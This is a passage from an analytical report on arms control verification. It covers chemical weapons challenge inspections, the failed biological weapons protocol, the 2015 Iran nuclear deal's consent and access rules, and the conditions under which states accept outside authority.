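The team sends the OPCW a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to base. The final report must describe how much access the host gave. The Council then considers whether the host broke the treaty and whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection. If the accuser did, it may have to pay some of the cost.

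### What the host may cover

Managed access is more fully developed in this treaty than in the nuclear safeguards agreements or the test ban. Part X lets an inspected state do the following, among other things:

- take sensitive papers out of offices;
- put covers over equipment, displays and computers, and log off computer systems;
- limit sample analysis to whether chemicals on the treaty's lists, or their breakdown products, are present;
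- make the inspectors choose a certain number or percentage of buildings at random, instead of seeing them all;
- in exceptional cases, let only individual inspectors into certain areas.

As under the test ban, the state must try to show by other means that whatever it covers or closes is not part of a violation. It might lift part of a cover, or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. Suppose inspectors came to a missile factory that another state suspected of filling warheads with nerve agent. The host could cover the guidance systems and set the inspectors' instruments to report only listed chemicals, and the inspectors could still learn whether nerve agent was there.

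Limiting the analysis to listed chemicals can leave banned weapons undetected, because the treaty bans any toxic chemical meant as a weapon, whether or not it is listed. Novichok nerve agents, which poisoned a former Russian spy in the English city of Salisbury in 2018, were not listed until 2020. Until then, an instrument set to report only listed chemicals could have missed them.

The state may also take account of its constitutional rules on searches and property, and do what is necessary to protect national security, but it may not use either to conceal a violation. In practice, the state decides what to reveal and inspectors can only report what they were not shown, so a determined violator could probably prevent them from proving a violation but would find it much harder to get a clean report.

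### Industry support and the Senate's conditions

The chemical industry could have stopped the treaty in the United States but became one of its main supporters. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the trade body for the largest American producers, advised the negotiators and helped to test inspection procedures in real plants. Its members did not make chemical weapons and wanted the public to know it. They also wanted to protect their sales abroad, because the treaty restricts trade in some chemicals with countries outside it. The association estimated that American companies could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the Senate refused to ratify. By then the companies knew that inspectors would mostly check quantities of known chemicals, and that managed access would protect their processes.

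The Senate approved the convention by 74 votes to 26 on April 24, 1997, five days before it took effect, and attached 28 conditions. One barred inspectors from sending samples taken in the United States to laboratories abroad. Another required the government to get a warrant if the owner of private property refused an inspection. A routine inspection requires an administrative warrant, while a challenge inspection requires a criminal warrant, for which the government must show a judge probable cause. The treaty permits the warrant rule because it recognizes constitutional limits on searches.

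In the 1998 law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention, Congress kept a power to refuse inspections that the treaty does not allow. The president may refuse an inspection of any facility in the United States if he determines that the inspection may threaten national security interests. The convention lets a state protect secrets during an inspection, but the state must still permit the inspection. A president who used this power would therefore break the treaty while obeying American law.

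No president has had to choose, because nobody has asked for a challenge inspection in the United States or anywhere else.

### Why no state has requested one

OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025), a background paper for a United Nations conference, confirms that no state had requested a challenge inspection in more than 28 years. Other OPCW inspections were common, with 4,891 at industrial sites and 3,518 connected with chemical weapons by August 2025. FDD's *Countering Iran's Covert Chemical Weapons Program* (2026), by a Washington think tank that favors a hard line on Iran, found in February 2026 that challenge inspections were still unused. In the disputes that reached the OPCW later that year, governments again chose other procedures.

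The threat of inspection has not kept every state honest, so it does not explain why accusers hold back from requesting inspections. Syria's government used chemical weapons repeatedly after it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013. The Council's vote is not much of an obstacle either, since it takes 31 members to stop an inspection. An accuser might hold back because it might have to reveal how it got its information, or face a retaliatory inspection of its own sites. The accused might also refuse entry, or the inspectors might find nothing.

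Iran fits all of these. The United States was accusing it of violations by the late 1990s but, Tucker notes, never asked for an inspection. A request would have exposed some of the intelligence behind American suspicions, and Iran could have demanded a visit to an American base in return. A search that found nothing would have helped Iran. According to FDD, American and Israeli assessments now describe work on turning drugs such as anesthetics into sprays that incapacitate or kill. A laboratory doing this work would look much like a pharmaceutical one.

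Fear of retaliation explains much less in Syria. When the Council agreed on a plan to destroy Syria's chemical weapons in September 2013, it also told the OPCW to inspect any other site that a member state identified as part of the program. Trapp (2019), in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, points out that this went beyond an ordinary challenge inspection because the Council could not vote to stop it. The procedure applied only to Syria, so Syria could not have used it against an accuser. No state ever invoked it, and the OPCW relied instead on missions that the Syrian government agreed to. Trapp, who had helped negotiate the convention and worked for the OPCW, thinks governments feared the political risks and worried that a failed inspection would damage the procedure itself.

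The United States, Britain and France took a different kind of risk in April 2018, when they fired more than 100 missiles at three Syrian sites a week after a chlorine attack on the town of Douma. Greengarden's *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* argues that they should have asked for an inspection first. But OPCW inspectors had already visited one of the targets, the Barzah research center, twice in 2017 under a separate Council decision, and had found no violations. Syria had put off the first visit, so the inspectors arrived more than five weeks after giving notice. A challenge inspection would have been faster, but it might also have produced another clean report on a site where the three governments were sure Syria was breaking the rules.

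The OPCW could never confirm that Syria's declaration was complete. After the government fell in December 2024, the new authorities let inspectors look for what the old government had hidden. According to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026), the OPCW confirmed the destruction of at least 42 aerial bombs, the first such work since 2014.

In Russia's case, the likely refusal matters most. After the Salisbury attack, Britain asked the OPCW to confirm which poison the attackers had used. British officials alluded to an undeclared Russian program but, as Trapp observes, never pursued it formally. In February 2026 Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden concluded that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny had died in prison two years earlier from epibatidine, a lethal toxin. They sent Russia written questions through the Council on March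 5, and Rampling, in *Statement to the 111th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*, called on Russia to answer them in full. Russia replied on March 13. France followed up with a letter on May 4, according to OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524 (Dated 4 May 2026)* (2026).

An inspection of the prison two years after the death would probably have found nothing, and the five governments may not have known where the poison came from. FDD (2026) urged them to request a technical assistance visit, a milder step than a challenge inspection. Russia itself chose such a visit when it accused Ukraine of using toxic substances. In November 2026, Russia was discussing a visit by experts with the OPCW, according to the Russian state news agency Sputnik. Four smaller states, Chad, Mauritania, Benin and Guinea-Bissau, similarly sent Sudan formal requests over alleged chemical attacks,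 according to the UK government's *Statement to the 109th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*.

Fear that an inspection would be refused or find nothing is the only explanation that fits all three countries. Fear of retaliation and the need to protect sources also contribute in some cases. Gentler procedures make it easier not to request an inspection, because an accuser can use them to put pressure on a government without staking its own credibility on what inspectors find in 84 hours.

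The unused right to request challenge inspections still influences governments. Israel signed the convention in 1993 but has not ratified it, and FDD lists possible challenge inspections at its nuclear sites among the reasons. The OPCW's ability to carry out a large challenge inspection at short notice is less certain than it was. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the organisation was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid.

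### Approval of converted plants and late destruction

A challenge inspection, however intrusive, lets outsiders inspect but gives them no veto. The convention requires outside approval in two other cases, both involving the remains of old weapons programs.

One is the conversion of weapons plants. Members must destroy any plant that has made chemical weapons since 1946, but a plant can often make something useful, and governments with little money wanted to keep theirs. Under Article V of OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, a state may ask to convert one to peaceful work "in exceptional cases of compelling need". It works like this:

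1. The state describes the plant, what it wants to make there and how it will convert it.
2. The Executive Council makes a recommendation, and the conference of all members decides and sets conditions.
3. The state removes the specialized equipment. The converted plant must be no easier to turn back to weapons than any other civilian plant.
4. For ten years after the OPCW certifies the work, inspectors may enter at any time and see everything. Managed access does not limit them.

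If the members refuse, the state has to destroy the plant. Fourteen states declared 97 plants. They destroyed 74 and converted the other 23, in five countries, to civilian use. Russia, which had inherited a large industry from the Soviet Union, was the main applicant. The members were fairly flexible. The treaty's deadline for conversions was April 2003, but when Libya joined in 2004 and wanted to turn its Rabta plant into a pharmaceutical factory, they changed the rules so that late joiners could apply.

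States gave up rather little by accepting this approval requirement. They had already agreed to stop making the weapons, so a refusal would have cost them money on some buildings without weakening anyone's defenses.

The other power was to extend the deadline for destroying chemical weapons. States had until April 29, 2007, and the conference could give them up to five more years. Most states with weapons asked for more time and got it. After April 2012, nobody could lawfully extend the deadline again, although the United States and Russia still had large stocks.

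Trapp describes how, after more than a year of negotiation, the members decided in December 2011 that destruction should continue as fast as possible, with a published schedule, regular reports and visits by the Council. They chose not to amend the treaty, which would have made lateness normal, or to declare the two countries in breach, which might have lost them the countries' cooperation. Iran cast the only vote against the decision. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States on July 7, 2023, more than 11 years late.

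This was a sensible way to deal with governments that were trying to comply. A refusal could have done little, since safely destroying thousands of tons of nerve and mustard agent takes years whatever a conference decides. By August 2025 states had destroyed all 72,304 tons they had declared.

### The biological protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans all biological weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then built the largest biological weapons program in history. In 1991 the treaty's members asked a group of government experts, known as VEREX, to study whether anyone could verify the ban.

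The experts examined 21 possible measures, from reading scientific publications to stationing monitors inside plants, and reported in 1993. They found that no single measure would be enough but that combinations could make compliance easier to judge. A negotiating group began work on a protocol in 1995. By March 2001 its chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had put together a compromise text of about 200 pages. It had three main parts:

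- Governments would declare their biodefense programs, high-containment laboratories, vaccine plants and certain work with dangerous microbes.
- An international staff would visit a selection of declared sites to encourage accurate declarations. The host would decide how much they saw.
- A member could ask for an investigation of a suspected attack or a suspect facility.

A facility investigation would go ahead only if a majority of the protocol's executive council voted for it. The United States had wanted this rule, which reversed the chemical treaty's and made inspections easier to block. The draft was therefore less intrusive than the chemical treaty, which the Senate had accepted in 1997.

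### The American rejection and the replies

On July 25, 2001, the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the group that the United States could not support the text and that redrafting would not fix it, because the approach was wrong for biology. In December, John Bolton, a senior State Department official, tried to end the group's mandate. The members suspended their conference for a year, and the negotiations never resumed.

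Mahley gave three main reasons. The protocol would not catch violators, it would endanger American biodefense, and it would expose companies' trade secrets.

The argument that biological weapons programs are hard to detect started from how fast bacteria grow. A state needs tons of agent to fight a war with chemical weapons, but some bacteria divide every half hour, so one cell can become about a million in ten hours. A government could keep a small frozen sample instead of a stockpile and grow what it needed in equipment that also makes vaccines. Staff could sterilize the equipment before inspectors arrived. Finding anthrax in a laboratory would prove little, because vaccine researchers need it too.

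Iraq's case seemed to support this view. In 1991, UN inspectors first visited Al Hakam, which Iraq presented as an animal feed factory. They had far stronger powers than the protocol would have given anyone, yet Iraq did not admit to having had an offensive program until July 1995. Supporters of inspection drew the opposite lesson, because the inspectors had helped force that admission by discovering that Iraq had imported about 39 tons of material for growing bacteria, far more than its hospitals could use. The inspectors had worked from records and inconsistencies, without finding a weapon.

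Britain and other supporters also replied that the Americans were asking too much, since nobody had claimed that random visits would uncover a secret laboratory. They argued that governments would learn from the declarations what was normal, and that a violator would have to keep its work away from its declared sites or lie about them and risk a visit. Mahley answered that honest countries would carry most of the burden while dishonest ones declared harmless sites.

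This is the hardest part of the dispute to settle. The protocol would probably have made cheating somewhat harder, but the United States was right that it could not have made anyone confident that a country was complying with the ban on biological weapons. Whether such a modest improvement justified the protocol depended on its drawbacks.

For the United States the risk was mostly in biodefense, where it had much more to inspect than other countries. A list of projects can show an enemy which diseases a country is unprepared for, even though the draft let governments withhold details about many smaller sites and let hosts control access during visits. A less flattering reason was that other countries might not have accepted some American projects as defensive, and the treaty allows work with microbes only for peaceful or protective purposes. In September 2001 *The New York Times* reported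 that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb, and that the Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory from commercial equipment and planned to make a stronger form of anthrax. The government called all of this defensive.

The trade-secret argument was stronger for biological inspections than for chemical ones. A drug company's most valuable property may be a microbe it has spent years improving, and an inspector who took a sample could grow more of it and would have the whole invention. American drug makers had also seen Russian officials visit Pfizer sites under a 1992 agreement between the United States, Britain and Russia, after which Russia accused the United States of keeping a weapons capability there. The drug industry's trade association opposed random visits. Supporters of the protocol answered that British practice visits had protected secrets and that hosts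 could refuse samples. But refusing samples would also have made the visits less useful for detection, which strengthened another American objection to the protocol.

### Why one set of inspections passed and the other failed

The refusal of the biological protocol was only partly due to the general dislike of arms control treaties in President George W. Bush's administration, which within a year also gave notice that it would leave the missile defense treaty with Russia. Administrations with different views of treaties had reservations about the protocol too. President Clinton's officials had already resisted much of the draft, and in 2009 the Obama administration announced that it would not seek to revive the talks.

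The two agreements also offered the United States very different benefits. Congress had ordered the destruction of most of the American chemical stockpile in 1985, before the chemical convention existed. The convention committed Russia and others to destroy theirs, and it protected American exports. The biological protocol offered no new disarmament, because its members had already renounced the weapons. It could only add information about whether they were keeping their promise, and American officials did not think that information would be good.

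Chemical companies supported the chemical weapons treaty. They had taken part in the negotiations from early on and faced a loss if it failed. Drug companies opposed the biological protocol, since they would have lost nothing if it failed and saw inspection visits as its only effect on them.

The order of events may have mattered too. In 1984 the United States proposed sweeping chemical inspections before its agencies had worked out what they would mean, and it then spent years narrowing that public commitment. By the time of the biological talks, those agencies knew what to look for and objected early. The draft was cut back so far that some Americans who favored inspections thought it too weak to defend.

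China, Iran, Pakistan and others also objected to parts of the text, and several wanted it to loosen export controls on biological equipment. But more than 50 countries had spoken in favor of finishing the negotiations that July, and after the American statement, none of the objecting countries had to say whether they would have signed.

### Talks since 2022

The lack of inspectors became awkward for the United States in 2022, when Russia claimed that American-funded laboratories in Ukraine were developing biological weapons. The United States denied it, but no international body could go and check. Russia asked the Security Council to investigate, but only China voted with it. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained.

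That December the members of the biological convention set up a working group on strengthening it, with compliance and verification on the agenda. This was the first formal opening to discuss the subject in two decades. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention, using an AI verification system that everyone could trust. He did not say who would run the system or what data governments would have to provide.

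The working group met in August and December 2025. It had hoped to finish by the end of that year but did not agree on any verification measures. It decides by consensus, so any member can block a result. Its mandate allows it to continue until the next review conference, which is due by the end of 2027.

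## Iran: outside approval of centrifuge research

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran made some of Iran's research on next-generation centrifuges depend on foreign consent. The deal took effect, unlike the Baruch Plan, which would have put research on atomic explosives under an international body. Iran could design a new centrifuge on a computer, but for ten years it needed the agreement of seven other parties to build a prototype.

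A centrifuge spins uranium gas to separate the lighter uranium-235 that reactors and bombs need. Iran's standard machine, the IR-1, is an inefficient design from the 1970s, and Iran's newer models enrich uranium several times as fast. Better centrifuges let a country make bomb material faster, with fewer machines and in a building that is easier to hide, so the other parties wanted limits on research as well as production.

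### Which centrifuges Iran could test

The deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), is annexed to UN Security Council Resolution 2231 (*UNSC Res 2231*, 2016). It let Iran run 5,060 of its roughly 19,000 installed centrifuges for ten years, all of them IR-1s. For 15 years, Iran could enrich uranium only to 3.67 percent, compared with about 90 percent for weapons-grade uranium, and could keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium.

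The research limits were more detailed. They ran for ten years from January 2016, when the deal's main commitments took effect.

| Model | Tests with uranium |
|---|---|
| IR-2m | Finish tests on an existing group of 164, then put them in storage |
| IR-4 | The same, then one machine and a group of up to 10 |
| IR-5 | One machine |
| IR-6 and IR-8 | Single machines and small to medium groups, then up to 30 machines after eight and a half years |
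| IR-6s and IR-7 | None |
| Any new type | None |

Iran could also spin as many as two machines of each named model without uranium. It could not build or test any gas centrifuge that the deal did not name, or switch to another method of enrichment, such as lasers. Iran got data from the tests but was not supposed to get any enriched uranium, so welded pipes behind the IR-6 and IR-8 machines mixed the enriched and depleted gas back together.

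These limits slowed Iran's research but did not stop it. After eight years Iran could start making IR-6 and IR-8 centrifuges without rotors (the parts that spin), up to 200 of each a year, and after ten years it could make complete machines. The text describes much of this as "consistent with its plan", meaning Iran's own plan. West Germany's arms limits had similarly been, formally, Adenauer's idea.

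The deal let Iran model new centrifuge types on computers but required outside approval before it built a prototype, probably because inspectors had some chance of noticing a prototype. The IAEA was to track Iran's rotor tubes and bellows for 20 years, but it had no comparable way to follow a simulation at a university. The negotiators did not apply this reasoning everywhere, since they also banned computer models of nuclear explosions, which would be just as hard to detect.

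### What needed the Joint Commission's consent

The power of approval belonged to a Joint Commission with eight members: Iran, China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. EEAS's *Annex IV*, the section of the deal that the EU's diplomatic service has published separately, lists what Iran had to bring to it:

- a prototype of any new type of centrifuge, for ten years;
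- "hot cells" larger than six cubic meters, for 15 years (these are shielded chambers for handling radioactive material, and big ones can be used to extract plutonium);
- the final design and fuel of the rebuilt research reactor at Arak;
- research on uranium-metal fuel for a reactor in Tehran, which Iran could propose only after year ten;
- certain detonation systems and high-speed cameras that suit bomb development, if Iran wanted them for non-nuclear work;
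- enrichment work with foreigners, including exports of the technology, for 15 years.

The Commission decided these requests by consensus. Iran had a vote, but any one of the other seven members could refuse. The deal set no deadline for deciding on a centrifuge prototype. Only the Arak design had a target date. The Commission was to aim to decide on it within three months, after which Iran could start a formal dispute.

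At Arak, the other parties combined the consent requirement with help. Iran agreed to fill the core vessel of its unfinished reactor with concrete, and they agreed to help it build a different one. According to figures in the UN Security Council text, the new reactor would produce about a kilogram of plutonium in each 250-day cycle. The IAEA counts 8 kilograms as enough for a bomb. Iran would also ship the spent fuel abroad.

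The Commission's work was confidential, so it is hard to judge how it used these powers. It was lenient at least once, around the time the deal took effect, when it let Iran keep 19 existing hot cells that were over the size limit. A request for a much faster centrifuge would have been a harder test, but the deal broke down too early to show how the members would have handled one.

### Twenty-four days to settle a dispute over access

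At Natanz, the main enrichment site, inspectors could come every day. The deal had a separate procedure for places Iran had not declared:

1. The IAEA explained its concerns and asked for clarification. If the answer did not satisfy it, it could request access, giving its reasons in writing.
2. Iran and the agency had 14 days from that request to agree on access or on another way to settle the matter.
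3. If they failed, the Joint Commission had seven days to advise on what Iran should do, by consensus or by a vote of any five members.
4. Iran then had three days to do it.

The five-vote rule meant that Iran, China and Russia could not together block a decision that the other five members supported. But after the United States left in 2018, the Europeans had only four votes and needed one more from Iran, China or Russia.

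Twenty-four days is much longer than the five days or so that a state can delay inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention. American critics said Iran could clean up a site before anyone arrived, and supporters answered that uranium leaves traces that are very hard to remove. The supporters seem to have been right about uranium. Inspectors later found traces at several undeclared sites, and Western officials suspect they came from a secret weapons program that ended in 2003, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). Research that used no nuclear material, such as work on detonators, would have been much easier to hide.

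If Iran refused to comply, the other parties could bring back UN sanctions. A party with a complaint had to take it through about 35 days of talks and could then notify the Security Council. The Council had 30 days to pass a resolution *continuing* the relief from sanctions, and if it did not, the old sanctions returned. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, so Russia and China could not use their vetoes to protect Iran. Baruch had wanted to remove that kind of protection in 1946, and the Iran deal removed it without changing the Council's rules.

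### The channel for nuclear purchases

Other countries could sell Iran nuclear equipment, and many industrial goods with possible nuclear uses, only with the approval of both the Security Council and a working group of Iran and the six powers. A government that wanted to allow a sale sent a proposal naming the item, the buyer and the intended use. The working group had 30 working days to consider the proposal and approved it if nobody objected. If someone did object, any two members could refer the proposal to the Joint Commission, which had ten working days to approve it by consensus in the working group's place.

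A purchase could therefore get through the working group if its members said nothing, while a new centrifuge needed an actual decision. The channel also let the IAEA visit the places where Iran used imported nuclear equipment, and let exporting governments check what Iran did with the other goods.

### What Iran received

In return, Iran mainly got relief from sanctions. The EU ended its nuclear-related restrictions on Iranian banking, insurance, oil, gas, shipping, gold and metals. The United States lifted measures that had punished foreign companies for dealing with Iran, but still generally barred American companies from doing so. Most of this relief came on the day the IAEA confirmed that Iran had removed the extra centrifuges and taken its other first steps, so neither side had to act long before the other.

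The other governments also accepted that Iran would keep enriching uranium, though the Security Council had been ordering it to stop since 2006. The Council endorsed the deal unanimously in 2015 (United Nations, *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement*, 2015).

Iran had been under heavy pressure. The Council had imposed several rounds of sanctions, and in 2012 the EU stopped buying Iranian oil while the United States threatened foreign banks that handled payments for it. Iran's oil exports roughly halved. Israel and the United States both spoke of using force. In June 2013 Iranians elected Hassan Rouhani, who had promised to get the sanctions lifted.

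Pressure alone does not explain the agreement, though. Between 2006 and 2013, as the sanctions tightened, Iran went from a few hundred centrifuges to about 19,000. It agreed to limits only after the United States signaled that Iran could keep some of its centrifuges.

### How the deal collapsed

President Trump withdrew from the deal in May 2018 and reimposed American sanctions. He argued that its limits expired too soon and that it ignored Iran's missiles and its conduct in the region. Until then, the IAEA had reported that Iran was keeping to the limits, except for slightly exceeding its allowance of heavy water, which some reactors use.

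Iran stayed within the limits for another year while European governments tried, mostly without success, to keep trade going. In July 2019 it exceeded the caps on its uranium stock and enrichment level, and in September it dropped the research limits. By November its nuclear chief was describing work on the IR-9, a prototype that the deal did not name and the Joint Commission had not approved. Iran said the deal entitled it to respond this way, and the text does record its warning that it would treat renewed sanctions as grounds to stop performing its commitments "in whole or in part".

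In 2021 Iran began enriching uranium to 60 percent and stopped applying the Additional Protocol. Talks with the Biden administration failed to restore the deal. ABC News reports that by June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent. That stockpile contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten times the IAEA's "significant quantity".

On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's board found that Iran had breached its safeguards agreement by failing to cooperate with the investigation of the uranium traces. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the same day. Inspectors planned to visit it on June 13, but Israel started bombing that day, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The United States joined the attack on June 22. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants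 known to be operating.

Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in late June under a law passed by its parliament, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). Its foreign ministry now says the attacks caused what others call non-compliance. That fairly explains why inspectors lost access to the bombed sites, but the board had found Iran non-compliant the day before the bombing began.

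In August 2025 Britain, France and Germany triggered the procedure for restoring UN sanctions. The United States had tried to use it in 2020, but most of the Security Council held that it had given up the right by leaving the deal. To try to prevent the sanctions, Iran's foreign minister signed an agreement on inspection procedures with the IAEA's director general in Cairo on September 9 (Ahmadova (2025), in *IAEA urges Iran to allow full verification of nuclear material*). The sanctions returned anyway on September 27, three weeks before the procedure for restoring them would have expired. Russia and China do not accept them as valid.

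According to IAEA (2025), inspectors had returned by November to many of the sites that the attacks had not hit, but not to the bombed ones.

### War and stalled talks in 2026

On February 28, 2026, Israel and the United States attacked Iran again, starting a war that lasted until a ceasefire on April 8. In June, Iran and the United States signed a memorandum giving them 60 days to negotiate a final nuclear agreement. According to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026), the memorandum called on Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium, and would have waived American sanctions without permanently ending them. The 60 days ended on August 17 without an agreement.

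On September 9 the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia and China voted against, so the Council is unlikely to act (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). Later that month, Iran's president said his country would accept verification only as part of a diplomatic agreement. Iran's ambassador to the IAEA called safe access to the bombed sites "materially impossible". The four Western governments behind the resolution replied that the IAEA sees no technical or safety reason to avoid the sites (UK government, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*, 2026).

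In the quarter before the board's November meeting, inspectors visited only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). The agency did not know exactly where the Isfahan plant was or whether it contained nuclear material. In early December, Iran's foreign minister said the country had never left the negotiating table, but that the United States must first meet seven demands or take steps to build trust (Xinhua, *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks*, 2026).

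### Iraq after 1991

Unlike Iraq after its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, Iran negotiated its limits and had a vote on the body that applied them. Security Council Resolution 687 offered Iraq a formal ceasefire only if it accepted the destruction of its chemical and biological weapons, longer-range missiles and nuclear weapons program. Iraq formally accepted, but the Council was using its power to bind states without their consent.

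A UN commission and the IAEA sent inspectors to Iraq who could go anywhere, seize documents and destroy equipment. After Iraq hid parts of its nuclear program, the UN Security Council banned all its nuclear work in August 1991, except for the use of radioactive isotopes in medicine, farming and industry. Iraq had no procedure for requesting approval of particular projects. In September, Iraqi guards kept inspectors in a Baghdad parking lot for four days because the inspectors would not hand back documents about the bomb program. The inspectors eventually left with the documents.

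The resolution promised to end the ban on Iraqi exports once disarmament was complete, but American leaders suggested that sanctions would stay as long as Saddam Hussein was in power. Iraq stopped cooperating in 1998, and the inspectors left that December, just before American and British air strikes. They returned in November 2002, when the United States was threatening to invade. By March 2003 they had found no revived weapons program, but the United States invaded that month anyway. American searchers later found some old chemical shells but no active program, and concluded that the nuclear effort had ended in 1991.

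### Does coerced acceptance last only as long as pressure and reward?

Iran's conduct after 2018 supports only part of this claim. As the reward disappeared and the pressure grew, Iran accepted less and less. The renewed American sanctions did not keep Iran within the limits, so pressure alone was not enough to hold the arrangement together. Iran's acceptance outlasted the reward by about a year, probably because Iran still hoped that European trade would replace some of what it had lost.

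Pressure achieved more in Iraq than in Iran, with hardly any credible reward, but it took a military defeat and later an invasion force on the border. Iraq also had much less to bargain with. It did not rebuild its weapons programs during the four years without inspectors, but sanctions and air patrols kept up the pressure throughout.

The 2015 deal is poor evidence that a coerced state will break its promise as soon as it can, because the United States left first, while Iran was largely complying. No one knows what Iran would have done if both sides had kept to the deal. Critics of the deal expected Iran simply to wait until January 2026, when its duty to seek approval for new centrifuge prototypes would have ended.

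Military force has not restored the inspectors' access. Before June 2025, the IAEA could report Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium to a tenth of a kilogram. In November 2026, after two bombing campaigns, it could not say where that uranium was.

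## When states have accepted outside authority

States have let outsiders inspect their strategic programs much more often than they have let outsiders approve them. The table compares the main agreements and proposals from the eight cases.

| Case | Degree of authority | Who decided | What the state kept back | What it received | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Ownership, with approval for some other work | A new international authority | American bombs, until late in the transition | Nothing, as it was never agreed | Never began |
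| West German arms, 1954 | Ban on some weapons, approval for others | NATO commander, then two-thirds of the WEU council | Weapons work abroad | Sovereignty and NATO membership | Loosened from 1958, mostly gone by 1984 |
| Japanese reprocessing, 1977 | Approval | United States, jointly with Japan | Plutonium for research | American fuel | Advance consent from 1988 |
| South Korean missiles, 1979 | Ceiling that needed American consent to raise | United States and South Korea | All work below the ceiling | Missile technology | Ended in 2021 |
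| NPT safeguards, 1970 | Inspection | IAEA staff and board | Trade secrets, naval fuel | Nuclear trade, neighbors' restraint | Still in force |
| Comprehensive test ban, 1996 | Ban with inspection | 30 of 51 council members | Weapons research without explosions | Rivals' restraint | Not yet in force |
| INF, START and New START | Bans or limits with inspection | The two governments | New designs within the limits | Cuts by the rival | INF ended in 2019, New START in 2026 |
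| Montreal Protocol exemptions | Ban, with approval for exceptions | Annual meeting of members | Old stocks, quarantine uses | Trade, others' cuts | Still in force |
| Chemical weapons, 1997 | Ban with inspection | OPCW council and conference | Secrets unrelated to chemical weapons | Rivals' disarmament, trade | Still in force |
| Biological protocol, 2001 | Inspection | A council of members | Control of access during visits | Little that Washington valued | Never adopted |
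| Iran, 2015 | Limits, inspection, and approval for new centrifuges | Joint Commission, by consensus | Some enrichment, computer design | Sanctions relief | Research limits dropped in 2019 |

Wherever outside approval took effect, the state subject to it had some part in the decision. West Germany voted on its own requests, Iran sat on the Joint Commission, and the United States attended the meetings that decided its methyl bromide exemptions. Taking part probably made the arrangement easier to accept, although none of these governments could approve its own work alone.

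All three allied vetoes weakened because the governments holding them came to want what they had been restricting, or cared more about the alliance than about the restriction. No nuclear-armed state in these cases has let outsiders approve its weapons work. The United States and Russia came closest, since they needed the consent of the Montreal Protocol's members for solvents used in their rockets.

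### Eight candidate conditions

The cases suggest eight conditions that might make a state more willing to accept outside authority:

1. Observers can tell forbidden work from permitted work.
2. The state gives up little that it still wants.
3. The terms are reciprocal, or someone pays for the inequality.
4. Outsiders control something the state needs.
5. The state can shield its secrets.
6. Industry gains from the agreement, or the agreement protects it.
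7. A shared fear or a crisis pushes governments to act.
8. The state can leave.

### Enough transparency, but not too much

Inspectors looking for forbidden weapons also see other things. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this is the main obstacle to arms control. In their model, one state can arm in secret and another can monitor it. The monitoring state must see enough to deter cheating, but if it learns too much, it may do better by using that information in an attack or an arms race than by keeping the agreement. An agreement is therefore possible only if the inspected state can safely allow enough monitoring to deter cheating.

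Coe and Vaynman conclude that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, some deal would always be available, however tempting it was to cheat. Both sides would save the cost of arming, and signing would not weaken either of them.

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe give two reasons why outside inspection is harder for some technologies than for others. The first is distinguishability, which depends on whether military and civilian versions look different, whether states develop and deploy them differently, and how quickly one can be converted into the other. The second is integration, or how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors of a widely used technology are more likely to come across secrets unrelated to the treaty.

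Some invented numbers show how these fit together. Suppose a state gains 60 if it cheats undetected and loses 40 if it gets caught. If the chance of detection is *p*, cheating is worth:

(1 − *p*) × 60 − *p* × 40 = 60 − 100*p*

Cheating is no longer worthwhile once *p* reaches 60 percent. Suppose each inspection adds 10 percentage points to *p* if the technology is distinguishable, but only 5 if it is not. Each inspection also reveals secrets worth 3 to the rival if the technology has few uses (a "niche" technology), or 6 if it is widely used. The rival values the deal at 40 and will abandon it if the secrets are worth more than that.

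| Technology | Inspections needed | Most the state can allow | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinguishable, niche | 6 | 13 | Long-range missiles since 1970 |
| Indistinguishable, niche | 12 | 13 | Nuclear fuel production |
| Distinguishable, widely used | 6 | 6 | Warships |
| Indistinguishable, widely used | 12 | 6 | Biotechnology since 1953 |

Only in the last row is there no number of inspections that satisfies both sides.

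The evidence for the two theories is fairly good. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspections, because spies could see a battleship under construction. Britain refused the inspections needed to limit armies and air forces, partly because inspectors would have seen how low its stocks of war material had fallen. In Iraq, the office that hid Saddam Hussein's weapons programs also protected him, and Coe and Vaynman cite recordings in which he and his officials discuss the danger inspections posed to the regime. The United States was trying to overthrow him and reportedly used the inspections to gather intelligence. Iraq therefore had a reason to obstruct inspectors even after it ended its weapons programs.

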